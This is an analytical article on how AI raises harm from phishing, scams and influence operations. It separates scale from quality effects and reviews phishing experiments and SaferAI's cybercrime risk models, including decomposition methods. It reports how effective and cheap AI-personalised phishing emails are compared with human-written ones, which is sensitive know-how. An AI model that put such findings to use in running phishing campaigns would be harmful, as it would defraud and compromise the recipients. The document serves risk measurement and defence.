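# Scale and quality effects in AI misuse uplift: evidence from phishing, scams and influence operations

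## What are the scale effect and the quality effect?

In phishing, a sender poses as a trusted party, such as a bank or employer, to get money, passwords or access from the recipient. Other scams use the same kind of deception over phone calls or long online conversations. Influence operations are covert, organised efforts to change what an audience believes or does, and they also depend on producing and distributing persuasive material. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write, translate and personalise text for all of these purposes at very low cost.

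Misuse uplift is the increase in what an attacker achieves with AI over what the same attacker would achieve without it. The scale effect is the part of that increase that comes from more attempts, either because more people take up the fraud or because each of them contacts more targets. The quality effect is the part that comes from a higher chance of success on each attempt. An attempt here means one approach to one target, such as an email, a call, a conversation or a published article.

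### Uplift and its baseline

Organisations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on AI assistance, lists several conflicting usages. RAND, a research institute, uses the word for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, uses it for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, without reference to a human user.

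All of these are comparisons with a baseline, which for misuse is the way of working without AI, such as bulk email or a skilled human writer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats an assisted user's capability as a function of the user's own capability, the AI's capability and the circumstances, and does not assume that AI always improves it. An unreliable model may well slow an expert down, so showing that AI amplified a user's capability requires a comparison with a stated baseline.

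*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the difference "marginal risk", the risk that a technology adds to what society already faces. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models existed, and spam filters catch some phishing whether a human or a machine wrote it. An AI system that can write a phishing email therefore adds risk only to the extent that it helps attackers achieve more than they already could. The paper checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against a framework based on this idea and found six incomplete, including the one on spear phishing. Those six could not show on their own that the models had added risk, though this does not make them wrong.

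Picking a baseline is difficult. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company treats a capability as a severe risk, uses the tools of about 2021 as its baseline. A risk counts as "net new" if nobody could have produced the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with those tools. Experimenters more often compare a group that has AI with a group that does not, but they have trouble keeping the second group from being exposed to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now contain AI output and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours.

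### From attacker to harm

AI can raise the harm from an attack at four points. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and described every one with the same four quantities. Their product is the expected harm:

$$
\text{harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{success per attempt} \times \text{harm per success}
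$$

The scale effect acts on the first two factors and the quality effect on the third. Murray and colleagues call roughly the same effects "volume uplift" and "efficacy uplift".

Harm per success, the loss or damage from one successful attempt, is separate from both effects. A fraudster who uses AI to pick out richer victims, or to keep a victim paying for longer, does more harm with the same number of messages and the same success rate. The fraud is "better" in an ordinary sense, but this is not a quality effect, because counting how many people fall for a message would not measure the added harm.

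The chain from attempt to success to harm applies loosely to influence operations. An attempt is a post or an article, and a success is a reader who changes their mind. The resulting harm is hard to measure in money.

### Generic and spear phishing

Generic phishing sends the same deceptive message to many people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, using details such as their job, colleagues or interests. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of the subject, described the trade-off attackers faced at the time. Personal messages work better, but the most advanced ones take skilled labour, because someone has to find a worthwhile target, research that person's contacts and write something plausible. Generic messages rarely work and are profitable only because so many are sent. The survey predicted that AI would soften this trade-off by letting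 more people run personal attacks, perhaps without even speaking the target's language, and by letting each attacker run more of them.

Spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches, according to figures from the security company Barracuda Networks cited in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026).

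The two effects are hard to separate in practice. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of personalisation: little or none, a rough knowledge of where and in what field someone works, and detailed knowledge of current projects and acquaintances. The human experts in the experiment worked at the middle level. They wrote one email about a research collaboration and sent it to all 25 students and researchers in a group, while the AI tool wrote a separate message for each of its targets. When AI is described as being "as good as a human expert", the comparison may therefore be with one clever email that happened to suit a small and fairly uniform group.

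Success per attempt also has two stages. The click rate is the share of recipients who press the link in a message, and it is the usual measure of success in phishing experiments. The conversion rate is the share of clicks or replies that end in money or access for the attacker. The attacker's success rate is the product of the two. Researchers can count clicks without hurting anyone, but they can't steal participants' money, so estimates of the conversion rate are largely guesswork. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they borrowed one from online marketing, where the median is 2.35% and rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry. If AI doubles the click rate, the attacker's success rate doubles only when the conversion rate stays the same. The conversion rate might fall, because a more interesting lure might attract many people who click out of curiosity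 and then stop at the page that asks for a password.

In an example with invented numbers, a fraudster sends 10,000 emails a week about an unpaid parcel fee. Of the recipients, 4% click, and 2.5% of those who click enter their card details and lose $100 each. That makes 400 clicks, ten victims and $1,000 in losses.

Suppose the fraudster now starts using AI, but only for chores such as translating the email for other countries. This has a pure scale effect, because the fraudster reaches 30,000 people a week with messages no more convincing than before. Thirty of them lose $100 each, for a total of $3,000.

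Or suppose the fraudster still sends 10,000 emails, but the model tailors each one to the recipient's town and usual courier, and the click rate rises to 12%. Thirty people again lose $100 each, for the same total of $3,000, but this time all of the increase is a quality effect.

Someone who saw only the weekly losses could not tell these two cases apart, or tell either from a third in which the original ten victims lose $300 each. In real campaigns, several factors tend to change at once, and dividing the gain among them requires logarithms.

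### How the baseline decides the label

A tool that writes personalized messages at close to bulk prices can produce a scale effect or a quality effect, depending on who uses it. Czybik and colleagues built such a tool to test the staff of a German university, and it produced a personalized email in about 45 seconds for roughly three cents.

A bulk spammer who until now sent everyone the same template gains quality from AI. The AI-written personal emails had a click rate of 10%, compared with about 4% for generic ones. The spammer can't send more emails and, if anything, sends fewer, because personal emails cost more than a template. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimate that an email costs one cent without AI and five cents with it, excluding labour. At those costs, a spammer with a fixed non-labour budget could send only a fifth as many emails.

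The same AI-written emails that would improve a spammer's messages would lower the quality of a skilled spear phisher's. In the same experiment, emails that a researcher wrote by hand for individual recipients had a click rate of 24%, higher than the AI tool's. The spear phisher would still gain a scale effect, because each handwritten email took an expert seven minutes, while the software was about nine times faster and an attacker can run many copies of it at once.

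A newcomer who would have sent no messages without AI increases the number of attackers, and so also contributes to the scale effect, however good the messages are.

It is easy to mistake an advantage over generic phishing emails for an advantage over all human-written ones. Czybik and colleagues conclude at one point that AI spear phishing surpasses "manual efforts in both effectiveness and efficiency". They are right about efficiency, but the AI emails were more effective only than the generic template, and the handwritten personal emails did more than twice as well. News coverage has the same problem. The headline *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones* rests on the experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in which 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails and 12% on generic ones. Emails written by human experts also reached 54%.

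A claim about quality needs to state its baseline, because neither baseline is right in every case. For predicting what will happen to the ordinary phishing email, bulk mail is the sensible comparison, since nearly all phishing is generic. If most of the damage comes from the rare personal messages, as Barracuda's figures suggest, the skilled human is the more informative comparison.

### Why the two need separate names

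Limiting how many messages an account may send does little against a more convincing message. Training people to recognise fraud makes them harder to fool but doesn't reduce the number of messages they receive. According to Murray and colleagues, more volume means that defenders face more frequent attacks and probably higher defence costs, while more efficacy means they are less likely to repel an attack once it has started.

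Public claims about AI and phishing often combine the scale effect and the quality effect. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), an article for business readers, predicts that phishing will increase drastically in both respects. It supports the prediction about quantity by reporting that automating the whole process cuts the cost of an attack by more than 95%. Whether quality increases depends on the baseline. In the article's experiment, 37% of recipients clicked on emails written by the model GPT-4 alone, 62% on GPT-4 emails edited by human experts, and 74% on emails written by experts. Using GPT-4 therefore lowered quality relative to a skilled human, even when experts edited its emails. The article also mentions newer work by the same researchers in which full automation matched or beat the earlier success rates.

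The title is still right on one reading. The article predicts that personal messages will become as cheap as mass mail. If bulk senders respond by switching to personal messages, the average phishing email will improve, even if no AI-written email is ever better than an expert's. This is probably the intended meaning, and it is a reasonable forecast. But it depends on what bulk senders decide to do, and it applies only to the average email, so people whom experts already target will not necessarily receive more convincing messages.

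Later publications also describe both effects. O'Neill and Heiding (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, expect attackers to work "more cheaply, quickly, and effectively" and the old trade-off between quality and economy to end. CivAI's *The Future of Phishing* asserts that AI is increasing both the quality and the number of attacks, and cites data indicating that phishing attacks more than doubled worldwide in the year after ChatGPT's release. The number of attacks doesn't measure their quality, and the rise is evidence of a scale effect only if AI caused it.

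## How can uplift be divided into a scale part and a quality part?

Multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes gives the total number of attempts, so the four-factor formula for harm shortens to three factors:

$$
H = N \times p \times L
$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the harm per success. The scale effect changes *N*, and the quality effect changes *p*.

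Suppose a fraudster makes 1,000 attempts without AI, 2% succeed, and each victim loses $500, for a total of $10,000. With AI, the same fraudster makes 5,000 attempts, 3% succeed, and the average loss falls to $400, perhaps because the new victims have less money. Total losses rise sixfold, by $50,000, to $60,000. The problem is how to divide that increase among the number of attempts, the success rate and the average loss, since all three changed at once.

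### Changing one factor at a time

The obvious method is to change one factor at a time and keep the other two at their no-AI values. Raising only the number of attempts to 5,000 increases harm by $40,000, from $10,000 to $50,000. Raising only the success rate adds $5,000, and lowering only the loss per victim subtracts $2,000.

These three amounts add up to $43,000, which leaves $7,000 unexplained. The rest is an interaction, an amount that appears only when factors change together and so can't be assigned to any single one. The 4,000 extra attempts also have the higher success rate, which adds $20,000 at the old loss of $500 per victim. But the fraudster now has 130 more victims than before, and each loses $100 less than victims did earlier, which subtracts $13,000.

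An analyst can still divide the interaction between scale and quality by convention. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), a study of why the price of coal power changed, splits the cross term of a two-factor product evenly between the two factors. An even split is reasonable, but the arithmetic doesn't require it.

Another way to remove the interaction is to change the factors one at a time, starting each change from where the last one ended. If attempts change first, then the success rate, then the loss per victim, the contributions are +$40,000, +$25,000 and −$15,000. In the reverse order, they are −$2,000 for the loss per victim, +$4,000 for the success rate and +$48,000 for attempts. Both sets sum to $50,000, but the quality effect is $25,000 in the first order and $4,000 in the second, and the analyst's choice of order is arbitrary.

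The order can decide which effect looks larger. Suppose AI triples the attempts and doubles the success rate, again raising the total from $10,000 to $60,000. If the change in attempts is counted first, the scale effect is $20,000 and the quality effect is $30,000. If the change in success rate is counted first, the scale effect is $40,000 and the quality effect is $10,000. Economists have a related problem when they compare the pay of two groups. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion.

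### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team. Applied to factors, the rule gives each one the average amount it adds across every possible order of introducing them.

Three factors can be changed in six orders. In the main example, the rise in attempts adds $40,000 in the two orders where it comes first, $48,000 in the two where it comes last, $60,000 in the one where only the success rate changes before it, and $32,000 in the one where only the loss per victim does. The average over all six orders is $44,667. The same procedure gives $13,167 for the success rate and −$7,833 for the loss per victim. The three averages sum to $50,000, apart from rounding.

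*Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) uses the method to explain the growth of services in 76 economies. It describes the method as the only attribution that ignores order, treats the components symmetrically and sums exactly to the observed change. For two factors, the method is equivalent to splitting the cross term evenly. However, *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* objects that averaging can merge cases that a researcher may want to tell apart. An average quality effect of $13,167 does not show that the effect ranged from $4,000 to $25,000 depending on the order.

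The measured scale effect also depends on whether the analyst splits it into parts. *Two Types of Tertiarization* notes that summing the Shapley values of several channels is not the same as merging the channels and computing one value. The scale effect is a merged channel because it covers both the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker. If the fivefold rise in attempts came from twice as many attackers each making 2.5 times as many attempts, and the analyst treats these as separate factors, their Shapley values sum to $45,167, compared with $44,667 for the merged channel. The $500 difference is small here, but it comes only from how the factors are grouped.

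### Taking logarithms

Both difficulties go away if the analyst divides the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it, and not the difference in dollars. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

$$
\ln\frac{H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{base}}} = \ln\frac{N_{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{base}}} + \ln\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \ln\frac{L_{\text{AI}}}{L_{\text{base}}}
$$

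In the example, the ratios are 5 for attempts, 1.5 for the success rate and 0.8 for the loss per victim. Their logarithms are about 1.609, 0.405 and −0.223, and the logarithm of the sixfold total is about 1.792. Dividing each of the three logarithms by 1.792 gives shares of about 90% for scale, 23% for quality and −12% for harm per success.

All six orders give the same answer here, so averaging over them changes nothing. Raising attempts from 1,000 to 5,000 multiplies harm by five whatever the success rate and the loss per victim are, so it always adds ln 5 to the logarithm of harm. For a pure product, then, each factor's Shapley value in logarithms is the logarithm of that factor's ratio.

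This shortcut works only if harm is a pure product. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) also uses logarithms, but it divides the growth of economic output among inputs and technologies whose contributions still depend on the order, so the full average over all orders is necessary.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Changed alone | Shapley value in dollars | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
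| Attempts (*N*) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | +$40,000 | +$44,667 | 90% |
| Success per attempt (*p*) | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | +$5,000 | +$13,167 | 23% |
| Harm per success (*L*) | $500 | $400 | 0.8 | −$2,000 | −$7,833 | −12% |
| Interaction | | | | +$7,000 | none | none |
| Total harm | $10,000 | $60,000 | 6 | +$50,000 | +$50,000 | 100% |

(Shares and Shapley values may not sum exactly because of rounding.)

The log shares of scale and quality also stay the same when either is split into smaller factors. If AI doubles the number of attackers and each makes 2.5 times as many attempts, the scale effect is ln 2 + ln 2.5, which equals ln 5, the log of the fivefold increase in total attempts. An analyst can likewise split the success rate into a click rate and a conversion rate without changing the scale effect. The larger effect is the one whose quantity grows by the larger factor, so if AI triples the success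 rate, the scale effect is larger only if total attempts more than triple. Phishing experiments measure the change in the success rate, or at least in the click rate, but not the change in the number of attempts.

Multiplying each share by the $50,000 increase gives the contributions in dollars, about $44,900 for scale, $11,300 for quality and −$6,200 for harm per success. This is the logarithmic mean Divisia index method, which *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) describes as increasingly common in studies of energy consumption.

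The log shares describe where an increase in harm came from, but they don't measure how much harm a defence would prevent. Cutting attempts back to 1,000, with the other factors at their AI levels, would reduce harm from $60,000 to $12,000, a saving of $48,000. Cutting only the success rate, back to 2%, would save $20,000. These savings add up to more than $60,000 because either defence alone would protect some of the same victims. To choose a defence, it is better to use these one-at-a-time savings, calculated from the world with AI, than log shares.

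They also can't be calculated in some cases. If attempts double while the success rate halves, total harm doesn't change, so the divisor is zero. If nobody attempted a certain attack before AI, the baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined.

### The SaferAI report

In December 2025 Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of decomposition to cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the report whose four-factor formula appeared earlier. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. Its nine models cover:

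- phishing by amateurs who divert a business payment
- data theft with purchased passwords
- phishing by criminals who steal logins and sell them
- attacks that flood a website with traffic
- ransomware against small companies
- ransomware against large companies
- sabotage of a small power utility
- sabotage of a large power utility
- espionage by a leading state

RAND's five-level scale of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states, supplies the labels for who is attacking.

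Each model starts with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. For ransomware against small companies, the baseline has 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts a year each, with a 6.4% chance of technical success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives roughly $102 million of damage a year. To get the figure of 10 groups, Barrett and colleagues start from about 700 partners of ransomware gangs, assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size, and then narrow them by target, method of extortion and way of breaking in. Their plausible range is 1 to 40 groups, so the baseline is very uncertain even before the effect of AI is added.

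The success probability is also a product, because an attacker has to succeed at every step of an attack. Barrett and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They make each step's probability conditional on success at the one before.

The project then asked experts to estimate the effect of AI, because no data connect a model's test scores to the number of criminals or to their success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, gives the form of the question: if a certain benchmark task is the hardest one an AI can solve, what value would this factor take for attackers who have that AI? An AI counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set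 of real software flaws.

The human part was a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave a best guess, a range and a confidence level for each factor, discussed their answers in an online workshop, and then estimated again. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own post about the project, the study took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, each a different security professional. A human expert then checked the simulated values for implausible ones.

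Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges to get a distribution of annual harm for three cases: no AI, AI at the level of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that solves the hardest tasks on both benchmarks.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Barrett and colleagues calculate efficacy uplift and volume uplift, their counterparts of the quality and scale effects, as ratios:

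$$
\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{base}}}
\qquad
\text{volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attackers}_{\text{AI}} \times \text{attempts per attacker}_{\text{AI}}}{\text{attackers}_{\text{base}} \times \text{attempts per attacker}_{\text{base}}}
$$

For the fraudster above, efficacy uplift is 1.5 and volume uplift is 5. Multiplying these together with the ratio for harm per success gives the sixfold total.

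They also discuss "target uplift", the extent to which AI lets attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims, but give no formula for it. They looked for signs of it by comparing paired scenarios for small and large companies and for small and large utilities. There was no clear sign in ransomware, since the number of groups attacking small companies grew while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For utilities the results were mixed. More attackers turned to the large ones, but successful attacks increased less on large utilities than on small ones. A move to larger victims would probably change two factors at once, lowering the success rate *p* and raising the harm per success *L*.

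The report divides the total using Shapley values in logarithms, which reduce to log ratios as above. It scales them differently, dividing each value by the sum of the absolute values so that the sizes add up to 100% when minus signs are ignored. On that scale, the fraudster's results would be 72% for attempts, 18% for success and −10% for harm per success, rather than 90%, 23% and −12%. This avoids division by zero when gains and losses cancel, but it hides the size of the overall change, since a factor can have a 70% share of either a tenfold increase or a barely visible one.

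### What the models found

AI at the late-2025 level raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. The simulated experts attributed this to existing AI models' ability to write personalised emails and gather information about recipients. An amateur also starts from a low level and so has more room to improve, although there was no consistent relation between an attacker's skill and the uplift across the scenarios.

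None of the four factors was the main driver across the scenarios. A factor that accounted for much of the change in one model could be negligible in another, or even reduce harm. The probability of success rose in seven scenarios, but not in data theft with purchased passwords or state espionage. Volume uplift was largest in amateur phishing and in data theft.

The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest driver of change in any scenario, even though AI makes messages nearly free. The simulated experts reasoned that criminals have limited infrastructure and that more attacks draw more police attention. The human experts disagreed about the same point for ransomware. Some thought AI would take over the most time-consuming technical work, while others doubted that groups would want to attract so much attention.

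Scale may sometimes have the largest effect even when no single scale factor does, because the report treats the number of attackers, which is also part of scale, as a separate factor. For example, two scale factors of 30% each would together outweigh a quality effect of 40%. The finding that no factor dominates is therefore partly a result of having four factors, and doesn't settle whether scale or quality matters more.

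The human experts' answers on ransomware also allow the quality effect to be divided by attack step. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that, with AI at the late-2025 level, most of the improvement in the success rate came from one step, in which an intruder already inside a network gains wider permissions. Moving from machine to machine contributed little. With the hypothetical stronger AI, the steps contributed more evenly.

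### How much weight the results can bear

Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against using them directly for decisions. The wide ranges support that warning. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' answers give a most likely annual loss of about $103 million with late-2025 AI, with a 5th percentile of $9 million and a 95th percentile of $1.7 billion.

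Almost all the estimates in the comparison across nine scenarios come from a language model simulating experts, and only the ransomware scenario has human estimates to check them against. In that scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

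This difference strongly affects the split between scale and quality, because the scale effect consists of quantities and the quality effect of probabilities. Suppose the simulated experts had assessed the fraudster above and put the number of attempts with AI 70% too low, at 1,500 instead of 5,000. The ratio for attempts would fall from 5 to 1.5, the same as the ratio for the success rate, and scale and quality would appear to be equal. The nine models probably understate the scale effect if the human experts are closer to the truth, but nobody knows whether the human experts are.

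The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's capability. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of criminals has no such limit. Some experts also made mistakes. One gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Other attempts to replace human panels have also had mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which evaluates language models as risk estimators, cites a study in which the models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings.

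Another weakness of the phishing result is that neither benchmark tests deception. Cybench and BountyBench measure technical hacking, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a suitable test for social engineering, the manipulation of people. The estimate of how much an amateur's emails improve is therefore extrapolated from how well a model finds flaws in software. It is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it is plausible and the simulated experts gave sensible reasons for it.

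Some of the negative values are artefacts. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools would hinder skilled operators and might mislead them. But skilled operators can stop using a bad tool, and the simulated experts themselves granted that a leading state could limit this friction.

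The rest of the explanation is statistical. Many baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, and the simulated experts tended to answer with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Suppose the most likely number of attackers at the baseline is 10, but a long upper tail pulls the mean up to 15. An estimator who thinks AI will add one attacker might answer "11, give or take two", which has a mean of 11. The calculation then shows a fall of about a quarter, even though the estimator expected a rise. This can happen with any of the four factors, so a small positive share in the results is suspect too.

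None of the models has faced a test against real incidents. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* lists this among the open problems.

### What the formula assumes

Total loss always equals the number of attempts, times the share that succeeded, times the average loss per success (*H* = *N* × *p* × *L*). But the result can be wrong when someone estimates the three factors separately and multiplies them, or changes one and holds the others fixed, because both steps assume that *N*, *p* and *L* do not affect one another.

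The assumption can fail if the success rate is averaged across attackers instead of messages. Suppose one fraudster sends 900 messages with a 1% success rate and another sends 100 with a 10% rate. Together they have 19 victims, but multiplying the average of their rates, 5.5%, by 1,000 messages gives 55. The formula requires the rate per message, which is 1.9%, but an expert who pictures a typical attacker may well give a figure closer to 5.5%.

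SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and the defences as fixed. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader named Fabien objected that these assumptions could matter more than any of the estimates. Attacks might multiply once they become very profitable, and defenders who are losing a lot of money would spend more on protection. Fabien preferred to ask experts directly for the total damage, so that they could account for these reactions. Fabien argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they disagree about the model, and the organisers have hidden this by choosing the model themselves.

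SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It also pointed out that a single figure for total damage can't show where the damage comes from. This is a good reason to use the method here, since separating scale from quality requires estimating each one. SaferAI conceded the other criticisms. It said that it could link the factors statistically, but that experts would then have to guess more numbers, and that the models' biggest drawback for now is probably that they are static.

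## What do phishing experiments show?

Phishing experiments measure click rates but not the number of attempts, because the experimenter decides how many emails to send. If the experimenter also records how long each email took to produce, those times roughly indicate how many more emails an attacker could produce with the same work. Two ratios are then enough to calculate the log split, one of click rates for quality and one of production times for scale. This calculation leaves out the conversion rate and the harm per success, so it assumes that AI changes neither.

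Two experiments report both figures. Czybik and colleagues tested the staff of a German university with small language models. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested 101 volunteers with a stronger model in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, the 2026 journal version of their 2024 preprint.

### Four kinds of email at one university

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment as part of TU Braunschweig's existing phishing training for its 7,741 employees. All of them were told that test emails were coming, but not when, and the emails followed over two weeks. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the exercise.

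The emails differed in their author and in whether they were generic or personal:

- The human-written generic email was a password-reset notice, much like those in the university's earlier training.
- The AI-written generic email invited staff to take a survey about internal communication. The researchers picked it from three candidates by the model GPT-4o.
- For the AI-written personal emails, software looked up each address on the web and composed a separate message from the results, usually about something academic such as a conference or a possible collaboration.
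- For the human-written personal emails, a senior security researcher wrote to 100 people individually, with five minutes to look up each person and two minutes to write.

Only 4,010 employees had public information linked to their addresses, so the other 3,731 could receive only generic emails.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published rate | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
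| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Personal, AI-written | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personal, human-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |

The published 10.0% click rate appears to be a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it is 10.4%.

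AI writing by itself showed no benefit. The generic AI email did slightly worse than the generic human one, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. However, each group received only one email, and the two emails were about different things. The AI email's survey invitation may have been less pressing than the human email's password reset, which would hide any advantage in the AI writing.

Personalized emails did much better than generic ones, and the researcher's did best. The comparison between the AI and the researcher is the cleanest in the experiment. Both used public information about the recipient and chose from the same set of invented senders, and the researcher's recipients were randomly selected from the people with public information. The researcher's click rate was 2.3 times the AI's. However, one person wrote all 100 human-written emails, so the result may reflect that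 person's talent as much as the ability of humans in general.

### How much personalisation added

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. They pooled the AI-written and human-written personalised emails, which had 354 clicks on 3,276 deliveries, and compared them with all generic emails, which had 144 clicks on 3,653. Without the human-written emails, the multiplier is 2.64.

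A bigger problem is that everyone who got a personal email had some public information online, while 85% of those who got a generic email had none. The researchers foresaw this and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 (5.9%) clicked, compared with 3.6% of the people without public information. The reason is unclear, but addresses with no public information online may more often belong to people who rarely read their university email.

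Compared with these better-matched controls, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The headline gain is the product of this and a second factor, which comes only from who received the emails:

$$
\underbrace{2.64}_{\text{headline gain}} \approx \underbrace{1.78}_{\text{personal email}} \times \underbrace{1.48}_{\text{different recipients}}
$$

On a logarithmic scale, the difference in recipients accounts for about 40% of the headline gain. The corrected figure is uncertain because it is based on 32 clicks. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.25 to 2.5. The gain is a factor of about 1.5 if the control is the AI-written generic email and 2.1 if it is the human-written one. Personalisation probably helped, but the abstract's phrase "almost triples" is too strong.

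The researchers divided recipients into three groups by how much the software had found out about them. The group with the longest profiles clicked least on the AI's personalized emails, an odd result that the controls also help explain.

| Length of profile | AI-written personal email | Generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

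People with a large online presence clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else, although these rates are based on only 10 to 12 clicks each. This suggests that the problem was probably the personal emails they received, rather than greater wariness. The researchers compared the texts and found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and included fewer concrete details in the email.

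This may reflect the weakness of the particular models used. The researchers chose open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, partly to protect the employees' privacy. In a small side trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The researchers therefore regard the AI's click rate as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### Scale and quality in the Braunschweig results

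Suppose a spear phisher who used to write each email by hand, at seven minutes apiece, switches to software that needs 45 seconds. The phisher can send 9.3 times as many emails in the same time, but each is only 0.43 times as likely to get a click:

$$
9.3 \times 0.43 \approx 4.0
$$

The phisher gets four times as many clicks. When the increase is measured in logarithms, scale accounts for 161% of it and quality for −61%, because the drop in quality cancels part of the gain from scale.

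The figure of 9.3 assumes a single graphics processor, and comparing costs gives a different ratio. An AI-written email costs about three cents. That is roughly a ninth of the cost of seven minutes of work at the world average wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their profit model, and about 1/134 of the cost at the US average. The scale effect therefore depends a good deal on whose labour the software replaces, but the quality ratio stays at 0.43 in every case.

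Personalising emails doesn't let a bulk spammer send more of them, so the result is nearly the reverse. If the spammer sends the same number of emails, clicks rise 1.8-fold and the whole increase is a quality effect. If the extra expense forces the spammer to send fewer, total clicks rise only if the number of emails falls by less than about 44%. A spammer on a fixed non-labour budget who can afford only a fifth as many emails, as in the earlier example, would get about a third of the original clicks. Personalisation suits an attacker with few targets, such as one trying to break into a single organisation, better than one with millions of addresses.

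### Equal click rates among 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited people in and around universities, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

The control group received a lightly edited spam email about a research workshop. Everyone in the second group received the same email, written by the experts, about a research collaboration. For the third group, an AI tool looked up each person and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email. The fourth group received emails from the same tool after two of the researchers had checked them and corrected any they thought needed it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

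| Group | Clicked | Click rate | Minutes per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (spam email) | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 15 |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 30 |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 1 |
| AI with human check | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 4.4 |

Taken at face value, these times mean that AI allows 15 times as many attempts per hour as the control email, and each attempt is 4.7 times as likely to get a click. Clicks per hour rise 70-fold, with 64% of the increase from scale and 36% from quality. Compared with the experts, AI allows 30 times as many attempts with nearly the same success rate (a ratio of 0.99), so almost all of the gain comes from scale.

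Human checking raised the click rate by only about two percentage points and made each email take more than four times as long. The researchers changed the text in 48% of the emails they checked, but three quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. They believe this kind of human help is already becoming redundant.

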